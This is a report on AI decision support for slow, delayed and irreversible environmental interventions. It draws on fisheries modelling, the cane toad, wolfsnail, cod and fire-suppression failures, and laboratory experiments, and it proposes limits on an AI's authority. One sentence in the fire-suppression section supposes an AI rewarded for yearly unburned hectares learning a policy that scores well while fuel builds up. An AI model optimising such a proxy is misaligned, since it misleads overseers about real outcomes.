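# AI decision support for slow, delayed and irreversible environmental interventions

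## What delay, uncertainty and irreversibility do to a decision

An environmental intervention is a deliberate change to an ecosystem, a landscape or the climate. Agencies release species, schedule water flow from dams, thin forests and cap the tonnage a fishing fleet may land. Software has helped forest managers with such choices since the 1970s, and some of that help now comes from artificial intelligence (AI). Advice on many of these interventions is hard to give and to check because the results come late, experts disagree about how the system works, and a mistake may be permanent.

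### The three difficulties

Feedback delay is the time between an intervention and the first observation that can show whether it worked. A crew can thin a dry forest in one season to make future wildfires less severe, but nobody can see whether the thinning worked until a fire reaches the stand, which may take twenty years.

Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities of its outcomes. The old forests of the western United States are an example. *Meeting the moment* (Manley, Povak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on decision tools for forests, reports an argument that these forests may no longer be viable in a changed climate, and that protecting them as they are may put the survival of any forest there at greater risk. Better records of the past would not settle that dispute, because it concerns a climate that nobody has yet observed.

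An intervention is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it would cost more or take longer than the people affected would accept. A fish species that breeds in a lake after its release usually stays there permanently. Felling an old forest is irreversible in the second sense, because the forest takes a few centuries to grow back. Losses from inaction can be just as permanent. The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* uses "ecosystem collapse" for the point past which an ecosystem loses its basic structure or stops working as it did, perhaps permanently. It gives a realistic possibility, with low confidence, that some coral reefs and boreal forests start to collapse from 2030. So a manager may know that a threshold exists without knowing where it lies or when the system will reach it.

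Managers can cope with delay, uncertainty or irreversibility on its own. A fishery example with invented numbers shows what happens when they combine.

Suppose a fish stock weighs 100,000 tonnes, and that below 40,000 tonnes too few adults remain to rebuild it. One group of biologists thinks the stock replaces 15,000 tonnes a year, and another thinks it replaces 5,000. The manager accepts the first estimate and sets the yearly catch limit at 15,000 tonnes. If the second group is right, the stock shrinks by 10,000 tonnes a year and reaches the threshold in six years. If a survey reveals the error after three years, 70,000 tonnes remain, and a lower limit lets the stock recover. But surveys at sea are noisy, which can make a decline hard to detect. If the trend becomes clear only after eight years, 20,000 tonnes remain, and the stock can't recover under any catch limit.

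The longest the manager can safely wait is the margin divided by the rate of loss, here 60,000 / 10,000 = 6 years. If the biologists had agreed on the correct figure, the catch limit would have been right from the start. If the signal had come within a year, the error would have reduced the stock by only 10,000 tonnes. If the stock could rebuild from any level, eight bad years would have led only to some poor catches afterwards. When uncertainty, delay and irreversibility occur together, the manager gets the evidence after the choice can no longer be changed. In a real fishery, the 40,000-tonne threshold for recovery would also be a guess.

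If the first group was right, setting the limit at 5,000 tonnes makes the fleet forgo 10,000 tonnes a year unnecessarily. In other cases, waiting is the irreversible option. For example, a species down to its last few dozen animals can die out while its managers collect better evidence for a captive breeding programme. Institutions still tend to wait. Manley and colleagues expect that managers will mostly keep to the status quo when they weigh a highly certain short-term gain against a later one that is only probable.

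### The same fishery as a formal problem

Decision theorists write a problem like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated decisions that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In the fishery, the state is the size of the stock at the start of the year, the action is the catch limit, and the reward is what the year's catch is worth. The transition probabilities are the chances of each possible stock size next year, given this year's size and catch limit.

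The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to represent any slow process that is still under way. If the fish take five years to mature, their total weight is not enough. The state must include the number of fish of each age, or the model will not account for a failed spawning season until the missing fish would have been old enough to catch.

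A policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing the manager may observe. "Close the fishery below 50,000 tonnes, and above that allow a tenth of the stock" is a policy. To solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is this year's reward, r₁ next year's, and so on. The symbol γ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each time step it lies in the future.

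The discount factor γ strongly affects how much weight a permanent loss gets. At γ = 0.95, a tonne of fish fifty years from now counts as about 0.08 of a tonne today, so losing the whole fishery permanently from year fifty weighs about as much as losing a year and a half of catch now. At γ = 0.99, the same loss weighs about as much as sixty years of catch. A policy that eventually destroys the stock can therefore rank best at 0.95 and far from best at 0.99, and the manager cannot determine which value to use from data about fish.

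The MDP also assumes that the manager knows the stock, which nobody does. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that assumption. The manager sees only imperfect signs of the true state, such as a survey, and acts on a probability distribution over states, updating it by Bayes' rule after each new sign. The state can also include which group of biologists is right. If the two groups start with equal odds, and a poor survey result is twice as likely if the second group is right, then one such result makes the odds two to one for the second group. Solving a POMDP can thus show that a low limit this year is worth the smaller catch because next year's survey will be informative.

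But it needs the starting odds and the chance of each survey result under each state. Under deep uncertainty, experts dispute these numbers. An analyst can enter numbers anyway, and the software will return an optimal policy just as precise as it would be if everyone had agreed on them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error on the rewards it collects, usually in a simulator. A simulator is nearly essential for managing a fishery, because a real fishery allows only one trial a year and errors could destroy it, whereas a simulator can run through thousands of years in an afternoon. However, the policy also learns any errors in how the simulator models the fish.

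Ecologists' long-standing answer to slow and uncertain systems is adaptive management, in which each round of action tests rival models and the results change the next round. In the fishery, the manager would record what each group of biologists predicts under this year's limit, compare the predictions with the next survey, and reset the limit in favour of whichever group did better. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (2023), which came out of a 2022 workshop at Harvard, divides the cycle into three steps: understand the world, act in it, and evaluate the impact. The cycle can move only as fast as evidence arrives, and it depends on monitoring, which Manley and colleagues noted that public land agencies have long underfunded.

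### What AI does in this field in 2026

An AI system can take four roles in such a decision. It can measure, for instance by counting fish in underwater video. It can forecast next year's stock. It can recommend a catch limit. It can also control equipment or schedules, such as the opening and closing of fishing grounds, without a person involved at each step. A biologist and a manager have a chance to catch a miscount before it harms any fish, but an error in control can do harm before anyone reviews it.

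Most present use is measurement. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, published in June, sorted the field into six areas of application. Five of them are ways of observing:

- images from camera traps and similar devices
- sound recordings
- tags that log an animal's movement and behaviour
- online data, for example on the wildlife trade
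- remote sensing from satellites and aircraft

The sixth area is "large language models and decision support", but much of that work consists of finding and summarising evidence or sorting species by likely extinction risk. Recommending actions is a small part of this area and is absent from the other five, and none of the six is devoted to control.

Other counts show the same pattern. Monitoring of animals' behaviour or numbers made up 77% of the use cases in *Transformative potential of digital systems for promoting human-wildlife coexistence*, a literature review that covers satellite tags and drones as well as AI. In OCTO's survey, *The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Ocean Conservation and Management* (2026), 100 ocean professionals described how they use AI now. Writing and editing help was the most common use, at 37%. Species identification and monitoring made up 22%, and a single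 category for modelling, forecasting, scenario planning, risk assessment and decision support made up 6%. Among the 92 who described uses they would like but do not yet have, 21% named that last category. These figures are rough, because only 190 people answered the survey, from mailing lists with thousands of members, but the gap between 22% and 6% is still wide and there is demand for the uses in the last category.

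#### Measuring

The British Bat Survey, which Ammar and colleagues used as their case study, is an example of measurement working well. Volunteers put out sound recorders, a program called BatDetect2 identifies species from the calls, and experts check the rare and difficult ones. The resulting population trends for each species inform conservation policy. Larger versions are attracting funding. *Inside the $100M AI bet to track wildlife across the Amazon* (Cornwall, 2026) described Amazon.ia, an initiative to follow the forest's animals in real time.

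*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 studies of AI for camera traps. Only 35% reported any use in the field, and 62% tested the system on anything beyond its training data, a share that has not risen since 2020. In those tests, performance fell by between six and nearly seventy points on the study's own scale. A manager who moves such a system to a new forest may therefore no longer know how reliable its counts are as observations in a POMDP.

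AI measurement shortens part of the feedback delay. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (Vuilliomenet, Jones and Wilson, 2026) describes how ecologists usually gather data for months, then upload them and analyse them in batches. A device that runs an AI model on site can report the same day. Denser counts also make a trend easier to distinguish from noise, and in the fishery above they might reveal the decline in year four instead of year eight. The rest of the delay is biological, such as the time fish take to mature, and better monitoring cannot shorten it.

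#### Forecasting

AI forecasting is strongest where outcomes are known quickly. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) reports that Google's warnings come up to seven days ahead for river floods and up to fifteen days ahead for cyclones. Many times a year, forecasters can therefore check a forecast against the outcome within about two weeks.

Ecological forecasters get few chances to check their forecasts. *The Doñana Digital Twin* (Paniw, 2026) presents a digital twin of a protected area in southern Spain, which is a virtual model that its operators keep updating with new data. It links models of births, deaths and population sizes to the interactions between species. Each year it produces a forecast under several scenarios of global change, carrying the uncertainty through every stage. Its developers also plan to score the forecasts against simple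 benchmark models once a year, so they will have only ten scores after a decade.

The Dangermond Preserve in California has a digital twin with nearly 1,000 map layers and live feeds from sensors and wildlife cameras. Its makers want conservationists to "test drive a species reintroduction" in it, but the working functions they describe in *A Digital Twin of Nature* (Santa Barbara Independent, 2026) are collecting and sharing data. *Conservation-focused digital twins* (Wright, 2026) sets out stages of maturity for such systems, from basic data collection to AI-assisted management, and calls the field "still emerging", although Wright works for Esri, the mapping company that helped build the Dangermond twin. General-purpose AI models of ecosystems are further off. The University of Oxford's *Scientists set out roadmap for the next generation of AI in ecology* (November 2026) announced a plan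 for them but no finished model.

#### Recommending

Forest management has the most developed recommendation tools. Manley and colleagues named two web platforms in the United States, the open-source Planscape and the proprietary Vibrant Planet. Such tools help managers choose where to thin or burn, by which method and in what order, and the newer ones let users change the priorities and see how the plan changes. Machine learning is used largely to produce the inputs, for example by mapping forest where field data are sparse. Manley and colleagues judged that AI alone "cannot supply the values, objectives, constraints, or legitimacy" that a decision needs.

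For more than a decade, the US Forest Service planned its national forests with FORPLAN, a program that used linear programming to compute optimal schedules. Few people outside the agency could follow how it reached its answers. The agency had largely dropped it by the late 1990s because such plans were not politically or socially viable, rather than because of any complaint about the mathematics.

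For nature reserves, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Sustainable Forestry Management* lists CAPTAIN, a tool that quantifies the trade-off between costs and biodiversity protection, and reinforcement learning methods for choosing which areas to protect. The listing is not evidence that any agency has bought land based on the software's output.

The best-known new project is further from recommending interventions than its publicity suggests. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) and Google have signed a three-year agreement to build SERIS, a system for assessing, anticipating and planning against ecosystem collapse (EcoPortal, *La UICN y Google crean un sistema basado en IA*, 2026). It will build on the IUCN's Red List of Ecosystems, and the experts who carry out assessments will try it first. The IUCN says it is needed because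 more than 90% of existing assessments are hard to access or have no link to the decisions that affect the ecosystem. SERIS will therefore start by improving the supply of risk assessments, and it is unclear whether it will ever recommend a particular restoration. Language models could plausibly help produce these assessments. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Evaluating AI agents on the IUCN Red List assessor exam*, found that the best model averaged 96% on the test for people who assess species.

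#### Controlling

Plenty of equipment already runs unattended, but it only takes measurements. The insect trap described on the *Technologies* page of MAMBO, a European monitoring project, lights itself, photographs moths and manages its own power for long periods. Control is absent from the six areas Ammar and colleagues list, but they looked only at applied ecology, so this is weak evidence about dam scheduling or automated pest control, which belong more to engineering and farming. Within ecology, the nearest thing to control is the automatic alert. Vuilliomenet and colleagues give collisions between ships and whales as one case where months of analysis are far too slow. A device on site can recognise the whale and send a warning, but a captain still has to slow the ship.

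## Past interventions that went wrong, and what was knowable at the time

Managers made four of the best-known mistakes in this field without AI: the release of cane toads in Australia, the release of a predatory snail on Pacific islands, the overfishing of Newfoundland's cod, and a century of putting out forest fires in western North America. An adviser at the time could have foreseen some of the damage, but not all of it, from evidence that already existed or could have been gathered quickly.

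### The cane toad

In the early 1930s, beetle grubs were eating the roots of Queensland's sugar cane. Arthur Bell of the state's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations heard at a 1932 conference in Puerto Rico that a large American toad was reducing beetle numbers there. In June 1935 his colleague Reginald Mungomery caught 102 of these toads in Hawaii and took them to an enclosure near Cairns, where they bred. The Bureau released 2,400 toads on 19 August, less than two months after the first arrived, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*.

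The Bureau had not studied what the toads might do to other wildlife. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* points out that the Bureau had not even established that the toads would eat the local beetles. A 1935 newspaper article, reprinted in *Toad Army Lands*, Miller's (2012) history of the press coverage, gave a reason to doubt that they would. The Puerto Rican beetle returns to the soil every morning, where a toad can catch it, but Queensland's grey-back beetle spends about 14 days in the trees between leaving the soil and coming back to lay eggs. The article concluded that only observation after the toads were established in large numbers could settle whether they would work. By then, nobody could remove them. A fenced plot with cane, trees, beetles and a few dozen toads could have tested the idea first.

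One prominent entomologist, Walter Froggatt, warned that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus" and persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. The prime minister lifted the ban in 1936 under pressure from Queensland. Froggatt had little support among scientists. Australia's national science body had endorsed the toad, and The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* reports that his peers accused him of "an incurable bias".

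The worst of the damage was harder to foresee, because nobody then understood what the toads' poison would do to Australian animals that tried to eat them. Yellow-spotted monitors, which are large lizards, declined by more than 90% after the toads reached them, according to *Choose your meals carefully*. The toads now occupy over 1.2 million square kilometres. An adviser in 1935 could not have predicted the lizards' decline, but could have said that the expected benefit was doubtful and the release permanent, which was reason enough to run a test.

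Evaluation came very late. In 1947 Bell conceded that the toad had not been much use against cane beetles, while the agriculture department was still telling graziers that the toad had greatly reduced the beetle problem. The first survey of harm to native animals appeared in 1975. *A famous failure* (Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown, 2020), the first analysis of whether the toads had helped the sugar industry, came 85 years after their release and found no significant increase in sugar production. It suggests that the toads may even have protected the beetles by eating ants and poisoning lizards that prey on them.

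### The rosy wolfsnail

The rosy wolfsnail hunts other snails by following their slime trails. It was meant to control the giant African snail, a crop pest that became established in Hawaii in 1936. *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs* reports that government and sugar industry bodies began looking for predators in 1947, and that 17 species of predatory snail, including the wolfsnail, were brought to the Hawaiian Islands.

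French Polynesia later released the wolfsnail too, on Tahiti in 1974 and on Moorea in 1977. Those islands had dozens of species of native tree snail, many of them found on only one island. Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, reports that nobody monitored either release. The first survey, on Moorea, took place in 1980. By 1982 the wolfsnail had spread widely, and in the areas it had invaded biologists found only small numbers of one tree snail species. By 1991 all *Partula*, the main genus of tree snail, appeared to be extinct on both islands. Across French Polynesia, about 75% of the tree snail species disappeared from the wild within a decade, and the African snail remained.

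Simple arithmetic would have shown the danger. Gerlach estimates that a wolfsnail eats 45 to 52 *Partula*-sized snails a year, while a *Partula* adult bears between about 4 and 41 young a year, depending on the species. Each wolfsnail therefore eats about as many snails as one to thirteen *Partula* adults bear in a year. The island of Raiatea had 3,000 wolfsnails per hectare in 1992. Gerlach calculates that they could eat at least 45,450 tree snails per hectare each year, but a hectare had never held more than about 36,700.

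That calculation was made afterwards, but the feeding and birth rates could have been measured in captive animals before 1974. Two geneticists had been studying Moorea's tree snails since 1962, so the expertise existed too. The predator was chosen because it eats snails, so it was always likely to eat the native ones.

The later releases are harder to excuse. *Moorean tree snail survival revisited* dates the wolfsnail's release on other Society Islands to the 1980s and 1990s, so some of these releases took place after biologists had documented the losses on Moorea.

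Monitoring would have helped only if surveys were frequent. The wolfsnail eliminated most populations within two years of reaching them, so a survey every five years would often have found only empty shells. A precaution on Huahine did help: in 1991, biologists collected 246 tree snails for captive breeding while the predator was still absent from the sites they surveyed. By 1994 the island had almost no tree snails left. Small wild populations have since turned up on several islands, and the breeding programme has re-established one species from a low point of four individuals. The loss is therefore partly reversible, though the repair has taken four decades.

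### Biological control that worked

Both of these releases were biological control, the use of one living thing to suppress another. The method can work very well. *The oral repellent*, a review of insect control, dates its worldwide spread to 1888, when Californians successfully controlled the cottony cushion scale, an insect pest. In 1926 Australia introduced an Argentinian moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, to control the prickly pear, a cactus that had become a serious weed, and this was also highly successful.

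People could see in advance that the toad had a much broader diet than the moth. The toad eats almost anything, while the moth's caterpillars feed on cactus and had little else to damage in Australia, which has no native cacti. Yet the moth's success made the toad easier to approve, because people counted both as examples of the same proven method. An adviser comparing a proposal with past successes has to check that the reasons for those successes also apply to the proposal.

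Famous cases can't show how often such releases succeed, because historians write about the disasters and triumphs and overlook animals that die out quietly. The Hawaiian programme provides a small count that includes these quiet failures. At least three of its 17 predatory snails became established, and most of the others probably had little lasting effect, good or bad. But one programme is not enough to establish a base rate, and a snail can become established without controlling the pest, or can do harm. Calculating a proper rate would require a complete list of releases and decades of follow-up on each. Such follow-up is rare, even for notorious cases like the cane toad. An AI adviser that quotes a probability of success for a new release should be able to name the list of releases it comes from.

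### Northern cod

In 1992 Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, which had been the largest cod fishery in the world. By 1993 six Canadian cod populations had collapsed so badly that the government had banned fishing for them.

Part of the trouble was the estimate of the cod stock. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, warn that assessors are likely to overestimate a stock if they judge its trend from the commercial fleet's catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes per hour of trawling. Suppose cod fill 100 squares of sea, with 1,000 tonnes in each. The stock then halves, and the remaining fish gather in 50 squares at the same density. Skippers find those squares, so their catch per hour stays the same, and an assessor who relies on it sees a stable stock. A research vessel that trawls squares at random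 finds nothing in about half of them and detects the decline.

The error also speeds up the loss. If the catch limit stays at 15,000 tonnes while the stock falls from 100,000 tonnes to 50,000, the share of the stock caught each year rises from 15% to 30%. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) found this pattern in cod populations, where the death rate from fishing rose as the populations collapsed.

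Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, questions whether catch rates were to blame and notes that researchers have not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the available data. Some assessors attributed the decline to more cod dying naturally, but Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, traced that conclusion to an analysis that assumed survey errors for different ages of fish were independent. Those errors can be related, because a survey that happens to pass through a dense shoal overcounts every age at once, and the next normal survey then seems to show a mass death.

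Others suspected that too few young fish had been joining the stock. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found no sign of this, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a 20% fall. Overfishing is the best-supported explanation, although a long cold period also preceded the collapse.

An adviser in the 1980s could have known that catch rates were a risky index of the stock, because fish that crowd together can keep catch rates high even as their numbers fall. Proving that the stock was collapsing would have been much harder. Closing the fishery was also very costly. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), which blames politics for the collapse, reports that 83% of Newfoundland's fishermen had not finished secondary school and that many were unprepared for any other work. A government in that position has strong reasons to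 prefer the optimistic estimate.

The stock recovered slowly after the closure. *Current freezing and thawing scenarios employed by North Atlantic fisheries* gives its total weight as 9,800 tonnes in 1995 and 481,300 tonnes in 2016. In 2019, 27 years after the closure, the spawning fish still amounted to 48% of the official lower limit for a healthy stock.

### Fire suppression

Over two days in 1910, fires burned 1.2 million hectares of forest in Idaho and Montana. The United States responded with a policy of aggressive fire suppression. For decades the policy appeared to work. *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* says it reduced the number and extent of wildfires.

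Many dry western forests used to burn often and mildly, partly because Indigenous people set fires on purpose. Without those fires, dead wood and small trees accumulated. Each year's statistics recorded the fires that crews had put out, but not how much fuel was left for the next one. An AI system rewarded for each year's unburned hectares would also learn to suppress fires, and it would score well for a long time.

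Suppression also changes which fires burn, because crews can put out mild fires more easily and the fires that escape are mostly fierce. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* tested this effect in a simulation. Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than twice as large as with no suppression. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the average rose by about 0.2, the same increase that 102 years of fuel build-up would cause without suppression. The result comes from a model, but it implies that removing the extra fuel would solve only part of the problem.

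Suppression explains only part of today's fires. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold*, a 2026 paper, cites an estimate that the dryness of the air accounts for 56% of the variation in area burned in the western United States between 1984 and 2020. A decision to fight a particular fire could also be right, since a fire near a town may kill people that week. The mistake was to judge the whole policy by the results of such single decisions. Foresters in 1910 could not have known how much the climate would warm, but they could have weighed the fuel on a few hundred plots every ten years and seen it building up long before the problem was severe.

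### How people handle delayed systems in the laboratory

Failures in real cases always have other possible explanations, such as lobbying or poor data. People still do badly in experiments that rule out most of these.

Part of the difficulty is inferring a stock from its flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath, and its flows are the rates at which it fills and drains. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All of the students had taken calculus. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96%) and when the most left (95%). Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

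The store was fullest at minute 13, when the number of people leaving first exceeded the number entering. But 29% of the students chose minute 8, when entries exceeded exits by the most. They had assumed that a stock rises and falls with its net flow. Simpler graphs and familiar settings did not eliminate the error.

The same mistake makes waiting to cut emissions look safe. *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) reports that most of the MIT graduate students tested thought greenhouse gas concentrations could stabilise while emissions exceeded removals. Anyone who believes this will expect a late cut in emissions to work almost at once.

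#### Reindeer and lichen

Erling Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* describes an experiment in which 48 people set reindeer quotas for 12 years in a district where earlier herds had overgrazed the lichen, the reindeer's winter food. Each participant controlled the whole district and had no rivals. All of them allowed too many reindeer. On average they earned 29% of what the best policy would have earned, and half earned less than 10%.

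Half of the participants also received the exact regrowth rate of lichen at each level. This raised earnings from about 15% of the maximum to 43%, which was still less than half of what was possible. Giving participants a description of how the lichen system works, tested as a separate treatment, had no significant effect.

A later version of the task, in Moxnes's *Are advice adhered to?*, was about as simple as such a task can be. Each participant managed a private pasture, with perfect measurements and no random variation, and tried to reach the largest sustainable herd as quickly as possible. The previous owner had increased the herd from 1,150 to 1,850 animals, and the lichen had thinned from 50 mm to 24.4 mm. Participants knew that 1,000 animals eat 4 mm a year.

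That was enough to work out the answer. In the last year 1,850 animals ate 7.4 mm, but the lichen thinned by only 2.5 mm, so it must have grown by 4.9 mm. That growth could feed about 1,225 animals, so any larger herd would have kept thinning the lichen. The best plan was to keep no animals in the first year, 1,056 in the second and 1,250 from then on. The 33 students who worked without advice kept an average of 1,701 in the first year. By year ten their lichen averaged 12 mm, half of what they started with.

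Students may not behave like professionals, and these students' only reward was a symbolic prize. But in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes found a similar pattern among 83 people, mostly from Norway's fishing industry. Each had sole rights to a simulated fish stock. They built on average 60% too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level.

#### The beer game

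The beer game is about actions that have not yet taken effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each orders beer from the next one up the chain. Deliveries take several weeks. Unsold beer costs money, and unfilled orders cost twice as much. Customers want four cases a week until week five, when demand rises to eight a week, and nothing else changes.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) collected results from 192 players of a beer distribution game and analysed the 44 whose teams had kept accurate records. Their costs averaged about ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although demand was only eight. Sterman estimated that players took account of only 34% of the beer they had already ordered, and they ordered more when it didn't arrive. Most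 players blamed outside events for swings they had caused.

A manager makes the same mistake by releasing more young fish every year because the number of adults hasn't risen, when the first batch is still too young to be counted as adults. Only the retailer saw customer demand, so the other players lacked some information. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) therefore told every player the range of possible demand and how likely each level was, but the swings persisted.

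#### Whether advice helps

Moxnes also gave 134 people in the simple reindeer task two conflicting pieces of advice. One expert recommended keeping 1,800 animals and watching what happened. The other correctly recommended removing the whole herd for a year and then rebuilding it. Some participants read the correct advice in the words of an activist who blamed the previous owner's greed, and others read it as an argument about growth and grazing.

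| | Average herd in the first year | Average lichen in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,701 | 12 mm |
| Conflicting advice, correct side argued from growth and grazing | 1,450 | 19 mm |
| Conflicting advice, correct side argued by the activist | 1,240 | 25 mm |
| Best policy | 0 | 30 mm |

Both versions helped, but only 8% of the participants followed the correct advice exactly. The activist, who offered no evidence about this pasture, did better than the expert who explained the mechanism. In *Challenges for sustainability*, Moxnes (2023) later found that good expert advice counteracts the habit of waiting to see, but most of the benefit disappears once misleading advice supports waiting. An AI system can therefore recommend the right action and explain it correctly but have little effect on what people do.

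Letting people try a model of the system may work better. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* repeated the reindeer task with a small interactive model of lichen growth added to the instructions. Its initial results suggest participants misjudged the system less, starting with their first attempt.

### Warning signs

An adviser could have noticed each of these signs before the outcome was known.

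| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the intervention on its local target | Cane toad | Run an enclosed trial that includes the target's normal habits |
| The case for it rests on a success elsewhere | Cane toad | Check that the reason for that success applies here |
| The first survey would come after the loss could be complete | Rosy wolfsnail | Survey more often, and keep a captive or protected reserve |
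| The main index depends on where people choose to look | Northern cod | Compare it with a survey at randomly chosen places |
| Yearly results are good, but nobody measures what is accumulating | Fire suppression | Measure the accumulating quantity directly |
| A plan keeps things steady while the stock is shrinking | Reindeer experiments | Calculate growth and removal separately |
| Someone proposes more action before the last one could have worked | Beer game | List every action still in progress and when its effect is due |

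## Sorting the decision and fixing what the AI may do

The northern cod catch limits and the cane toad release were different kinds of decision. Fishery managers set a new limit every year, so they can correct a bad one if the evidence comes in time. The Bureau could not undo its release of the toads. Somebody has to establish which kind of decision an intervention involves before anyone builds an AI system to advise on it, because this determines which methods can work and how much of the decision the system can safely take over.

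### Seven screening questions

Adaptive management suits fewer decisions than its popularity suggests. Johnson and Pine (2026), in *Governing for Learning*, complain that people use the term for nearly any management process, from routine monitoring to political compromise. They list seven questions for an agency to answer before using adaptive management, and advise it to consider another method if any answer is no. The table applies these questions to the invented fishery from the first section and to the cane toad.

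| Question | Yearly catch limit | Cane toad release, 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision maker have legal authority? | Yes, in national waters | Contested: the federal government banned further releases for a time |
| Does the decision recur? | Yes, every year | No |
| Can the people affected compromise enough to agree on measurable objectives? | Often, with effort | Unknown |
| Is there a finite set of choices? | Yes, for example limits in steps of 1,000 tonnes | Yes: release, don't release, or run a trial |
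| Can scientists build plausible models and quantify the key uncertainties? | Yes: the stock replaces 5,000 or 15,000 tonnes a year | Barely: nobody had shown that the toads would eat the beetles |
| Can monitoring track the system and test the predictions? | Yes, though surveys are noisy | Possibly, but the first survey of harm to wildlife came in 1975 |
| Can the manager change course after learning more? | Yes | No |

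A developer can also use four of the questions to check whether the parts of a Markov decision process are available. Agreed objectives supply the rewards, the list of choices supplies the actions, the models supply the transition probabilities, and monitoring supplies the observations. If the answer to any of these questions is no, the developer has to guess the missing part. The questions about authority, recurrence and changing course concern whether the output can make any difference. For example, a perfect catch limit is of little use to a manager who has no power over the foreign boats that take half the fish.

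What to do after a "no" depends on the question. Where people are in conflict, Johnson and Pine separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. If people disagree about whether a dam release will harm trout, they can put forward models and test them through monitoring. Monitoring can't settle whether trout matter more than electricity, so that dispute needs a method that weighs objectives openly. If experts can't agree on the models or the probabilities, the manager needs a plan that holds up across many possible futures, with triggers for changing it.

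In *Adaptive Management*, a guide from the US Department of the Interior, Williams and Brown (2012) accept simpler, non-adaptive management where there is little doubt about what an action will do. They also advise against an adaptive approach when the likely improvement is worth less than the information would cost.

Adaptive management works by improving the next decision, so it does not suit a one-off irreversible act, however good the science is. Once a fish has been released into the only lake where it could live, the manager has no later decision to improve, and even excellent monitoring can only show whether the release was right. Before such an act, the manager needs to calculate how acting now compares with waiting and with running a trial.

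Decisions can recur across places as well as years, though. The rosy wolfsnail was released on several Pacific islands in turn, so prompt surveys on the first islands could have prevented the later releases. Whether a decision is a one-off therefore depends partly on how the agency plans it. An agency that releases a predator on ten islands in the same month makes one decision, but if it starts with one island and surveys the results before choosing whether to go on to the next, it has up to nine chances to stop.

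Johnson and Pine want agencies to answer the questions in writing. Staff trained in decision science would review the answers, and a senior manager would sign off and give reasons. Johnson and Pine expect this to eliminate most programmes that are adaptive only in name. They offer no data for this, but the rule is easy to try.

### Reversibility, delay and the AI's authority

The screening questions show whether a manager can learn from an intervention. How far to trust an AI system with it depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action and how soon a mistake would show. A system can have one of four levels of authority:

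- Report: it measures and forecasts but does not rank the options.
- Recommend: it ranks the options, and a person decides.
- Act within limits: it acts without asking, inside a range that people have set, and they can override it.
- Act freely: it chooses any action that serves its task.

The grid below uses four examples. One is a gene drive, a genetic change that an animal passes to nearly all its offspring instead of about half, so a small release can spread it through a wild population. The placements are judgements, and a project may belong in a different cell depending on its details.

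| | First results within a year or two | First results after many years |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly reversible | **Dam release.** Adaptive management. The AI may act within limits. | **Prescribed burn.** Adaptive management across many sites, with early measures such as fuel load. The AI may recommend. |
| Irreversible | **Gene drive in mosquitoes.** Contained trials, then a one-off decision tested against rival models. The AI may only report. | **Species introduction.** An enclosed trial, then a comparison of acting now and waiting. The AI may recommend. |

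A dam operator can change the flow within hours, and a breeding season or two may show how the fish respond. The limits on the AI would include a minimum flow, a maximum flow and a maximum rate of change. The rate matters because a sudden cut can strand fish on drying gravel. Shutting the gates could do the same harm, so the system also needs a safe fallback flow.

A prescribed burn, a fire that a crew sets to reduce fuel, involves two decisions. Choosing which stands to burn is mostly reversible, because undergrowth returns within years. The benefit may not show until a wildfire arrives decades later. Lighting the fire can cause irreversible harm, because it can escape and destroy homes the same afternoon. An AI system can recommend stands and suitable weather, but the person in charge of the crew should decide whether to light the fire.

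The gene drive is in the faster column because mosquitoes breed quickly. A drive in mice would take longer to show results. But fast results help little here, because the drive may have spread across a border before they arrive. Ranking the options would also mean weighing the interests of several countries that may never have agreed on objectives. The AI therefore gets less authority here than with an introduced species, where results are slower but one agency can often set the objectives.

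None of the four examples justifies letting the AI act freely. That level of freedom suits actions whose worst outcome is trivial, such as setting when a sound recorder switches on.

Limiting the AI's authority can bias an agency towards waiting. If a recommendation to start captive breeding goes unsigned for two years, the agency has in effect chosen to wait, without anyone being accountable for that choice. Every recommendation therefore needs an estimate of the harm delay would cause and a date by which a named person must accept or reject it in writing.

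### Who decides and who answers for the result

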